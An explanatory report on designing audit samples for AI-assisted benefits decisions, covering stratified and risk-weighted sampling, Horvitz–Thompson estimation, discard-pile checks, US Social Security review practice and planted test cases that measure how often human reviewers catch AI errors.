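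Three quarters of the variance came from the group that nobody had examined, which held 60% of the questions. The sample from that group had 3 faulty queries in 40, which is compatible with a rate from 1.6% to 20.4%, or between 5 and 62 of its 305 questions. Another 60 checks in that group would have cut the overall standard error from 2.7 percentage points to about 1.9. At the benefits agency, the equivalent group is the many routine claims that nobody appeals or queries.

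### How to divide 400 reviews

The simplest division is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the caseload. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the lowest standard error for the overall rate. It sets the number of reviews in each stratum in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p))

The square root measures how much outcomes vary within the stratum. It is 0.10 at a defect rate of 1% and 0.32 at 12%, so a high-risk decision is about three times as likely to be reviewed as a low-risk one.

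The table below compares the options using the invented caseload's true rates. The last column gives the number of purely random reviews that would produce the same standard error. The figures leave out the finite-population correction, which would lower each standard error by about 2%.

| Allocation | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Standard error | Equivalent random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
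| Simple random | about 320 | about 60 | about 20 | 0.70 points | 400 |
| Proportional | 320 | 60 | 20 | 0.69 points | 414 |
| Neyman | 254 | 94 | 52 | 0.63 points | 500 |
| Equal | 133 | 133 | 134 | 0.75 points | 349 |

Proportional allocation improves precision only as much as 14 extra reviews would, because the strata predict defects poorly. Even among high-risk decisions, 88% are correct. Stratifying removes the chance error from drawing too many or too few decisions from a stratum, but not the error from drawing an unlucky set within it. In this caseload, differences between strata account for only 3% of the variance, and differences within them account for the other 97%.

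Stratifying improves the estimate more when the strata separate right outputs from wrong ones more sharply. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, took datasets in which people had already judged every AI output, hid the judgements, and revealed only those for the outputs that each sampling method selected. They sorted the outputs into ten bands by an automatic score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. Without the bands, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher on datasets of human preferences, and more than twice as high for many of the question-answering systems. When they shuffled the scores at random, the bands no longer reduced the error.

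They then tried something closer to Neyman allocation, moving reviews towards bands where the scores implied more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, nearly all the scores in the top band were close to certainty, so the rule cut that band's reviews from 25 to 5. But human judges had found 23% of the answers in that band unsupported by their evidence. An agency would make the same mistake if it stopped checking claims because the AI seemed sure of them.

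Neyman allocation has this weakness because it depends on the defect rates that the agency is trying to measure. One remedy, which *Position* (2025) proposes for testing language models, is to estimate the variation in each stratum from a small pilot and allocate the rest of the budget accordingly. When defects are rare, the pilot can mislead badly. If the agency reviewed 60 low-risk decisions, it would find no defects about 55% of the time. The estimated variation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further reviews to low-risk decisions, which make up 80% of the caseload. The allocation rule in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against this by setting minimums for the estimated variation and the number of reviews in every stratum.

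A more cautious approach moves only part of the way from proportional to Neyman allocation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grouped test questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied in meaning. It estimated the variation in each group from the smaller model's consistency and added a constant of 0.75. Since the estimate cannot exceed 0.5, the formula never samples one group at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. The method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than simple random sampling for the same precision. Savings may be smaller in other designs. When people check an AI judge's ratings, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) puts the saving from varying the review rate between strata at 12.9% at most, and only where the judge is far more reliable in one stratum than in another.

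Proportional allocation is a sensible starting point for the benefits agency, as Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend. The agency can adjust the allocation after several months, once it has found enough defects in each stratum to estimate the rates.

### A usable figure for each group

The better reason to stratify is that the agency needs to know the defect rate in each group, and a random sample may contain too few decisions from some groups to measure it precisely. A random sample of 400 decisions includes about 20 high-risk ones. If 2 of those are defective, the Wilson interval for the high-risk defect rate is 2.8% to 30.1%. A manager could not tell whether high-risk decisions are about as reliable as the rest or are defective nearly a third of the time.

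The agency can fix this by setting a minimum number of reviews per stratum. Suppose it reviews 200 low-risk, 100 medium-risk and 100 high-risk decisions. If it finds 12 defects in the high-risk stratum, the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%, so the high-risk rate is clearly worse than the agency's overall rate. In this example, the standard error for the overall rate is 0.66 points, slightly better than under proportional allocation. The low-risk estimate becomes less precise, however. With 2 defects in 200 reviews, its interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%.

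The minimum sample for each stratum depends on the defect rate the agency wants to rule out. If 30 reviews find no defects, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 reviews with no defects. If a stratum is too small or the budget too tight, the agency can combine several months of reviews before reporting a rate for that stratum. Setting a minimum is a mild form of oversampling; the next section covers deliberate oversampling of risky cases.

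### Which strata to use

Before drawing the sample, the agency must be able to assign every decision to exactly one stratum using information already in the case system. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, lists class, domain, subgroup and the model's confidence as groupings that testers often know before they pay for expert review. The agency could consider five groupings for AI-assisted decisions.

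**Decision type.** Refusals and awards go wrong for different reasons and harm different people, so the agency will want a separate rate for each. The AI's recommended outcome may also predict its errors well. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (ECIR 2026), Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues had three language models judge how relevant documents were to search queries. They sampled the judgements one at a time, compared each with a human label, and stopped once the estimated margin of error fell to 0.05. The models made more mistakes on some labels than on others, and the label a model assigned predicted its mistakes better than any other single feature they tested.

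When they stratified by that label, they needed 12% to 76% fewer human labels than with simple random sampling to estimate the average size of the models' errors. Adding the model's probability for its label raised the largest saving to 86%, from about 824 labels to 115, but made the results less stable. The largest savings call for some caution because the procedure relied on Wald intervals and stopped as soon as the margin looked small enough, which can happen early if the first few labels are unusually consistent. The published tables give average estimates and costs over ten runs, but not how often the intervals contained the true value.

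Stratifying increased the number of labels Merlo and colleagues needed to estimate Cohen's kappa on a collection where the models had marked over 85% of documents irrelevant. For one model, the number rose from about 1,300 to between 1,800 and 3,000, because their kappa estimator needs a fair number of labels from every stratum, however small. A sample stratified to estimate a defect rate may therefore be inefficient for measuring agreement.

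Reviewers can stratify cases by the confidence score that many AI systems report with their answers. These scores are often too high, but that does not bias the estimate, because the score only determines which group a case goes into and reviewers establish the defect rate in each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using up to five confidence bands and 200 checked answers at a time. Sampling each band in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 points in the estimate of a model's accuracy, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. The best possible allocation would have given 2.41.

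Dividing the 200 checks equally between the bands raised the error to 4.56 points, much worse than not stratifying. The model was highly confident about most questions, so equal allocation put most of the checks in bands that held few of the questions. Teams are prone to this mistake because an equal split looks fair.

**Grouping decisions by whether the first line accepted or changed the output** helps with the problem, noted earlier, that a random sample contains hardly any wrongful overrides. If caseworkers approved every escaped error unchanged, the invented caseload has 9,320 approved decisions with 160 defects (1.7%) and 680 changed decisions with 40 defects (5.9%). A random sample of 400 would include about 27 changed decisions. If the agency instead reviewed 300 approved and 100 changed decisions, it would expect to find about six wrongful overrides and five escaped errors. The standard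 error for the overall rate would rise only from 0.70 to 0.72 percentage points.

Stratifying by affected population can reveal a high defect rate in a small group that an acceptable overall rate would hide. Suppose 300 claimants a month need an interpreter. A random sample would include about 12 of their claims, and finding no defects in those 12 would still be compatible with a defect rate as high as 22%. The agency should choose which groups to sample separately by asking who might be badly served, even if there is no sign yet that decisions about them are worse.

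**Model version.** If a new version of the AI goes live on the 20th of the month, a combined rate of 2.0% could be an average of 1.5% under the old version and 3.0% under the new one. If the agency records the version with each decision, it can draw enough cases from both.

Stratifying by all of these at once would leave too few reviews in each stratum. Three decision types, three confidence bands, two first-line responses, four populations and two model versions make 144 strata, with fewer than three reviews each on average. Liu, Zou and colleagues had the same problem with only 100 labels. Ten score bands in each of four task groups made 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels, and using five bands per group gave a smaller error. The agency would do better to stratify by the one or two groupings where it most needs separate figures. It can still record the others for every reviewed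 case and, after several months, break the results down by them using the same sampling weights.

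## When does a risk-based sample help, and when does it mislead?

In a random sample of 400 decisions from the invented caseload, reviewers read about 392 correct files to find 8 defects. The agency can find more defects by having reviewers check the cases most likely to be wrong. But that sample doesn't represent the caseload, and anyone who uses its defect rate as the agency's will greatly overestimate how often the agency makes errors.

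### From a risk score to a chance of selection

A risk score combines how likely a decision is to be wrong with how much harm an error would do. Evidence about likelihood can come from earlier reviews, from low AI confidence or from unusual features, such as a type of document that the AI has rarely processed. The simplest score is likelihood times harm. The agency then shares out its reviews in proportion to the scores:

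inclusion probability = number of reviews × score / sum of all scores

Suppose the agency guesses the three defect rates correctly, at 1%, 4% and 12%, and rates the harm of a typical error at 3 out of 10 for low-risk decisions, 4 for medium-risk and 8 for high-risk. The scores are 0.03, 0.16 and 0.96, and over all 10,000 decisions they add up to 960. A high-risk decision therefore has a 400 × 0.96/960, or 40%, chance of selection. The chance is 6.7% for a medium-risk decision and 1.25% for a low-risk one, which works out at about 200, 100 and 100 reviews. (If the formula gives a decision a probability above 1, the agency reviews it for certain and shares the remaining reviews among the rest.)

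The draw still has to be random. If the agency took the 400 highest scores, it would review only high-risk decisions, and the other 9,500 would have no chance of selection.

### 29 defects instead of 8

| Stratum | Reviews | Sampling weight | Expected defects in sample | Defects they represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Medium risk | 100 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| High risk | 200 | 2.5 | 24 | 60 |
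| All decisions | 400 | | 29 | 200 |

Reviewers now find about 29 defects instead of 8, so the agency can correct more than three times as many wrong decisions and has far more examples of how errors happen. But the raw defect rate in the sample is 7.25% (29/400), more than three times the true rate. Weighting the results corrects the estimate to 2.0% (200/10,000).

The raw rate is also useless for following a trend, because it changes with the mix of reviews. If the agency reviewed 50 low-, 50 medium- and 300 high-risk decisions the next month, it would expect a raw rate of 9.6% even though its decisions were no worse.

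The weighted estimate is right on average but less precise than one from a simple random sample. Its standard error is about 0.86 percentage points instead of 0.70, so the 400 reviews measure the defect rate only as well as 267 random ones would. Low-risk decisions account for 86% of the variance. Each low-risk defect that reviewers find adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimate. In about 37% of months they will find none, and the estimate would be around 1.2%. In a month when they find two, it would be around 2.8%.

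Finding defects and measuring their rate require different samples. The agency would find the most defects, about 48, by using all 400 reviews on high-risk decisions, but it would learn nothing about the rest. With the Neyman allocation described earlier, it would get the most precise estimate of the overall rate but find only about 12 or 13 defects. That allocation makes a high-risk decision about three times as likely to be reviewed as a low-risk one, whereas the risk-based sample makes it 32 times as likely.

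### Horvitz–Thompson weighting

The weighting in the table is a case of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. It works even when every decision has its own inclusion probability:

estimated number of defects = sum over reviewed decisions of y/π

Here y is 1 for a defect and 0 for a correct decision, and π is the decision's inclusion probability. Dividing the total by the number of decisions in the caseload gives the defect rate.

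The estimator is right on average because the two effects of π cancel out. A defect with a 40% chance of selection is in the sample 40% of the time and counts as 2.5 defects when it is, so on average it counts as one. A defect with a 1.25% chance is rarely in the sample but counts as 80 when it is. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The agency needs to store each decision's inclusion probability when it draws the sample, because the score may change before the estimate is calculated.

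Weighting cannot correct for decisions that have no chance of being sampled. Suppose the agency stops reviewing low-risk decisions and splits its 400 reviews equally between the other two strata. It would estimate 120 defects, or 1.2% of the caseload, by assuming that low-risk decisions contain none. The estimate would be the same whether the low-risk stratum held 80 defects or 800, and extra reviews in the other strata would not reveal how many it held.

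Every decision therefore needs a minimum inclusion probability, and it must not be too close to zero. With a minimum of 0.1%, the agency would review 8 low-risk decisions a month, each with a weight of 1,000. In about 92% of months, reviewers would find no low-risk defects and the estimate would be around 1.2%. In most of the other months, they would find one and the estimate would be around 11.2%. The estimates would average 2.0% over many years, but they would vary too much from month to month for managers to use.

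A small medical audit had a similar problem. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests AI systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A panel of five AI judges supplied the reference answers for 552 patient-trial pairs, and a clinician checked 32 of them. The researchers divided the pairs into four groups according to which of two systems agreed with the reference answer, and sampled the groups equally. Both systems agreed with it on 82.1% of all pairs, but those pairs made up only a quarter of the audit. The researchers deliberately oversampled disagreements because the reference answers were most likely to be wrong, and most likely to affect the comparison, where systems disagreed with them.

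The clinician's first verdict, given without seeing the reference answer, differed from it on 15 of the 32 pairs. We can infer little about the other 520 pairs from that 47% disagreement rate, and the paper rightly states that the audit is "not an estimate of unconditional corpus-level clinician agreement". The researchers later weighted the verdicts the clinician gave after seeing the panel's reasoning and reconsidering. This produced a kappa of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.93, counting the ten pairs that the clinician called ambiguous as half agreements. Each audited pair from the largest group represented about 57 pairs, so one verdict could change the weighted result substantially.

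### When a risk score improves precision

The benefits agency lost precision because its score weighted the sample much too heavily toward high-risk cases to measure the error rate well. With milder weighting and a score that predicts errors well, risk-based sampling can both find more errors and measure their rate more precisely.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine strata with risk scores. They allocate reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size, and within each stratum they give riskier cases a higher chance of selection. They then weight the results to correct for these unequal chances. The estimate is unbiased if every case has a non-zero chance of selection, the draws within a stratum are independent, and the weights do not make the variance infinite.

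The two Amazon researchers compared this method with its two components on six datasets. The figures below are the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of each method, so a value above 1 is an improvement.

| Dataset | Model's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Risk score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
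| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

On the proprietary data, 500 labels were as useful as about 3,200 random ones. On the breast cancer data, the risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random, which is a reason to keep them. However, the combination did worse than the risk score alone on a second set of handwritten digits, scoring 2.20 against 3.44 with 80 labels.

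Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination does better than each of its components under conditions they call mild. An agency can't check those conditions in advance, though, because they depend on the error rates it is trying to measure. The experiments are better evidence, but in them the researchers usually reduced the relative differences between scores. On MNIST they raised each score to the power of 0.25, so a case with 16 times the score was only twice as likely to be sampled. They tried a range of exponents and published a table of representative results, so an agency that has to choose an exponent beforehand may do less well.

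A benefits agency should expect gains nearer the bottom of the table than the top. The errors in these datasets are the model's own, and its confidence score may predict them well. A defect in an AI-assisted decision is either a model error that a caseworker missed or an error that a caseworker introduced, and the AI's confidence may be a much weaker guide to those.

Pinterest uses risk-based sampling every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. The company wants to know what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It gives each item a selection weight:

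weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε keeps items with very low scores eligible for selection. New items without a score get the day's median. Views belong in the weight because the company is measuring views rather than items. Similarly, a benefits agency would have good reason to sample large claims more often if it wanted to estimate the money it wrongly withheld rather than the number of wrong decisions.

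Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas at Pinterest, the share of violations in the risk-based samples was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as in samples weighted by views alone. The gain in the precision of the estimated violation rate may be much smaller. Dobi and colleagues warn that uneven weights can make the effective sample much smaller than the number of items labelled, and their direct comparison of interval widths comes from a simulation. They don't report Pinterest's actual violation rates, which are confidential.

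The daily samples run from 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy area, far more than people could label in a day, so an AI judge labels them and people check a random subset. On a test set, the judge's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, in relative terms. Pinterest monitors the judge's error rates but prefers not to correct the headline figure for them, so labelling errors remain in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in the mix of content cause more day-to-day movement in the estimate than sampling error does.

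They also note that a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are rare. In the benefits agency's sample, one false alarm on a low-risk file would add 80 nonexistent defects to the estimate. An adjudicator who has time to check only some of the flagged files should therefore start with the low-risk ones.

### The feedback loop

Agencies often have little to build a risk score from except their own past findings, which come mostly from places reviewers have already looked. Suppose two regions each decide 5,000 claims with a defect rate of 2%, but the agency starts by reviewing 300 claims from the north and 100 from the south. On average, reviewers find six defects in the north and two in the south. If the next month's score depends on the number of defects found, the north gets 300 reviews again. The findings will seem to justify this every month, although both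 regions have the same defect rate.

Using the defect rate among reviewed claims instead of the count removes that mistake, but it doesn't help find errors in claims that nobody reviews. If the AI starts to misread a new style of bank statement in claims with low risk scores, reviewers won't see those claims, and the next scoring model, trained on their findings, will give such claims low scores too.

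The minimum inclusion probability is the usual remedy, and it works better for large faults than for small ones. Suppose the new statements appear in 400 low-risk claims a month and cause 200 extra defects, roughly doubling the agency's overall defect rate. With a minimum of 1.25%, or 100 low-risk reviews, reviewers have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of these defects in the first month. On average they would find three or four low-risk defects instead of one, and the weighted estimate would rise to around 4%. With a minimum of 0.1%, the chance of seeing one falls to 18%. If the fault causes only 20 defects a month, the chance is 22% even with 100 low-risk reviews, and reviewers would take four or five months on average to find the first one.

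Finding a few of these defects is not enough if they get too little weight in training the next score. Of the 29 defects expected in the sample, 24 come from the high-risk stratum and one from the low-risk stratum. Training on those raw counts would put the high-risk share of defects at 83%, when the true share is 30%. The agency should therefore use the sampling weights when it trains the score as well as when it estimates the rate.

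Other organisations could copy a check that Pinterest runs when it updates its scoring model. It estimates the violation rate with the old scores, with the new scores and, optionally, with no score. The estimates should agree within their margins of error, because a change of score should affect only their precision. The estimate with no score is the most useful for detecting a feedback loop, since the new model may have inherited the old one's blind spots.

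### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have a more direct way to test whether a filter is missing things. In US litigation, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Each side typically uses search terms or AI to discard most of its documents unread, and the other side may suspect that some of those were relevant. An elusion test checks for this by drawing a random sample from the discarded documents and using it to estimate how many are relevant. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite federal court decisions from 2018 and 2023 that discuss such tests.

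The guidelines to The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, published in 2023, direct most of the sampling to excluded documents. The default is to sample 400 of the documents that the search terms kept and 6,000 of those they excluded, or 1,200 if the exclusion was based on metadata, such as file details. The lawyers then compare the estimated number of relevant documents in each group and consider whether the missed ones were important.

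The discard pile needs a large sample because even a low error rate in a large pile can mean many missed documents. Suppose search terms exclude 900,000 documents, of which 0.5% are relevant. A sample of 400 that found two relevant documents would be compatible with about 1,200 to 16,200 missed documents. A sample of 6,000 that found 30 would narrow the range to about 3,200 to 6,400.

Each month, the benefits agency reviews 100 cases from its low-risk stratum, which holds the cases its risk score would otherwise set aside. That is too few to estimate the stratum's defect rate precisely, but after a year the agency would have 1,200 reviews. If reviewers found 12 defects among them, the agency could put the rate between 0.6% and 1.7%. It could get an estimate sooner by reviewing a single large low-risk sample, which would be especially useful just after a change to the risk score.

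### How US Social Security separates the two aims

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a risk-based review alongside a random one. State agencies decide disability claims on its behalf, and the law requires the SSA to check at least half of their favourable decisions before payment starts. According to the SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), a predictive model selects claims at random from the decisions "most likely to be incorrect". The SSA's *Annual Data for Pre-effectuation Review (PER) of Disability Determinations* adds that the model identifies awards with a high probability of an error that could turn them into denials.

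In fiscal year 2024, reviewers checked 354,496 awards, or 51.3% of the total, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. They sent back 14,616, and the agency expected 5,707 of those to become denials. It estimated the programme's total cost, including appeals, at $74 million and the lifetime savings at $919 million. Reviewing half of all awards screens out errors on a scale that a 4% sample could not.

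To measure accuracy, the agency draws a separate random sample of about 70 favourable and 70 unfavourable decisions from every state each quarter. It weights the results to represent the full workload, as the Social Security Administration's *Annual Data for Disability Determination Services (DDS) Accuracy* describes. The sample comes to roughly 28,000 reviews a year across the 50 states. That is less than a tenth as many as the risk-based review, but these reviews can be used to estimate an accuracy rate for each state.

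The agency's own documents sometimes blur the distinction. The annual report says that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of "all" favourable decisions in the main disability insurance programme. That figure is the unweighted share of reviewed decisions whose outcome did not change (4,677 of 269,286 changed, or 1.7%). Reviewers returned 4.4% as deficient. The Social Security Administration's *Introduction to the Federal Quality Review* (2026) also describes the cases selected for quality review as representative of each year's caseload. That description fits the random sample, but not one that a model has picked for likely errors.

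Here the confusion probably makes the state agencies look slightly worse than they are. Across both disability programmes, 1.6% of the reviewed awards were due to become denials. The rate for all awards would be 0.8% if the unreviewed awards contained no such errors, and 1.6% if they contained them at the same rate as the reviewed ones. The risk-based review can't show where in that range the true rate lies, or even confirm that the model selects the half with more errors.

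A review of awards cannot find people whom a state wrongly denied, either. The agency has a discretionary review for denials, which also uses a predictive model to pick error-prone cases. States must correct every deficiency this review finds, but these deficiencies don't count against a state's measured accuracy.

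## What can sentinel cases detect?

Random and risk-based samples come from decisions that the agency has already made, and nobody knows in advance which of them are wrong. The agency chooses or makes a sentinel case for a particular purpose, often with the right answer already settled. People use the term for three different things:

| Sentinel | What the agency does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
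| Planted case | Puts a case with a known answer in the ordinary queue | How often the first line catches an AI error |
| Fixed panel | Re-runs the same past cases through the AI after every change | Whether the AI's answers have moved |
| Watched site or case type | Reviews one office or one kind of claim closely all the time | Whether a new problem has appeared there |

### Planting errors in the queue

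The second line plants a case by taking a past claim whose correct decision is settled, changing the name and dates, and attaching a wrong AI recommendation. A caseworker receives it like any other claim. If the caseworker approves the recommendation, the second line records a miss and stops the letter from being sent.

Suppose the agency plants 50 errors in a month and caseworkers catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 66% to 90%. The AI makes 800 errors a month in the invented caseload, so an estimated 160 escape, with a range of roughly 80 to 270. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the AI's real ones.

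A caseworker could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation, so the agency should also plant correct recommendations, including some that look doubtful. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, does something similar with blood samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the laboratory submitted 317 disguised test samples to its own analysts between September 2015 and July 2018. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol, and the analysts reported none in any of them.

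The right answer to a planted case has to be beyond dispute. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of an AI's scores for teaching videos to see whether 12 experts would notice, and then had to discard 8 as invalid. They had screened out cases where the experts' consensus was unclear or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Such screening is necessary, but it probably leaves errors that are clearer than average.

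### How many planted errors people catch

An 80% catch rate would be high by the standards of recent experiments. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%), even though the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

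Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. An agency therefore can't replace planted cases by asking caseworkers how sure they feel. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which physicians did no better. Twenty primary care physicians each edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

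The catch rate also depends on how much checking the reviewer does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single AI model reviewed drafts containing one wrong figure. The model caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but a benefits agency that halves the time allowed per claim should not assume last year's catch rate still applies.

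### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Later studies found the same effect in searches of baggage images and mammograms. People who approve an AI's decisions may therefore miss a larger share of its errors as the AI improves and errors become rarer.

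Adding targets can improve detection. In another study by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained airport screeners searched several sets of bags, most with few banned objects and one with many. They detected banned objects better in the set with many, and Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over when banned objects became rare again.

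Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested something closer to a planted case. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary searches. They found a larger share of these Ts when 50 extra searches, all containing a T, were scattered among 250 ordinary ones, and their false alarms did not rise significantly. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every extra search contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because the extra searches drew people's eyes towards shapes like the planted letter but did not make them inspect more of the display.

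If caseworkers behave similarly, planting cases with misread savings will not help them notice missing income. None of these experiments involved people reading case files, though, so the size of the effect in a benefits office is uncertain. Planting cases may also work no better than getting a second opinion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

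If planting makes caseworkers more alert, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate without planting. The effect should be small in the invented caseload, where 50 planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations from 8.0% to about 8.5%. If the AI made only 50 errors in 10,000 cases, planting 50 more would double that share. The alertness may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That comparison involves very few people, and across all the tasks a visible failure made no difference to later detection. Even so, an agency that tells caseworkers immediately when they miss a planted error should avoid planting another right afterwards.

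### Threat images and gold questions

Airports plant cases on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the airport records the share of projected threats that each screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

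Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for the oversampling of missed threats, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added it to a bag. Some screeners may therefore have noticed that the image was altered instead of recognizing the weapon, in which case 88% overstates the share of real threats they would detect.

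Companies that pay people to label data mix gold questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) quotes a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A caseworker who decides 400 claims a month would therefore get 20. The benefits agency needs 25 such caseworkers to handle 10,000 claims, so the rule would require 500 planted cases a month, ten times as many as in the example above.

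With 50 planted errors a month, each caseworker gets about two. After a year, a caseworker who had caught 19 of 24 would have a detection rate with an interval from about 60% to 91%, which is too wide to justify praise or blame. The agency can use planted cases to measure its first line as a whole, or perhaps a large team, but not individuals.

The proportion of positive cases among the gold questions also affects which errors people make. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were gold questions with feedback. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the ordinary images, but either 20% or 50% of the gold ones. When they made up 20% of the gold images, people missed roughly 35–40% of the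 cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy ones. When they made up 50%, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

A benefits agency could face the same trade-off. If planting sentinel cases raised the share of AI errors that caseworkers catch from 80% to 85%, 40 fewer errors would escape each month. But if caseworkers also became warier and wrongly overrode 0.9% of the AI's correct recommendations, up from 0.4%, the extra 43 or so wrong decisions would cancel the gain.

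### Objections to planting

Caseworkers may recognise the planted cases. Suppose they recognised 17 of the 50, about the share of airport images that screeners found unrealistic, and caught all 17. They would then have caught only 23 of the other 33, or 70%, which implies about 240 escaped errors a month instead of 160. Copying a whole past file should produce fewer giveaways than pasting a false bank statement into a new one, much as projected threats looked more natural in a bag than in a tray. The agency can also ask caseworkers which cases they suspected and exclude those from the catch rate. It also needs a steady supply of new cases, because workers who see gold questions from a small pool start to recognise and flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that workers can also share the answers.

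The catch rate depends on how hard the planted errors are to find, which is chosen by whoever plants them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Most AI systems tested in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also caught more of the errors planted in scientific papers as the errors became more blatant. The kind of error matters too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and a group of AI systems caught 93 between them. All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

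The benefits agency can make its planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. Its monthly random sample of 400 should contain about 32 AI errors, of which caseworkers will have corrected about 26. The agency should copy from all 32, because a set made only from the six or so that caseworkers missed would be harder to catch than the AI's usual errors. The set will still be imperfect, because the agency can only copy errors that its second-line reviewers noticed, and they may overlook omissions too.

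A planted case could also affect a real decision. The agency should never attach a false recommendation to a live claim, because a real person could lose their benefit if the error were missed. A copied case under an invented identity is much safer, but the agency still has to block payments and letters, check every day that it has withdrawn each planted case, and keep them all out of its caseload statistics and the AI's training data. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that the Houston laboratory's case managers stand between the analysts and the people who request tests, so they can slip test cases into the workflow. An agency could give the same job to whoever assigns claims.

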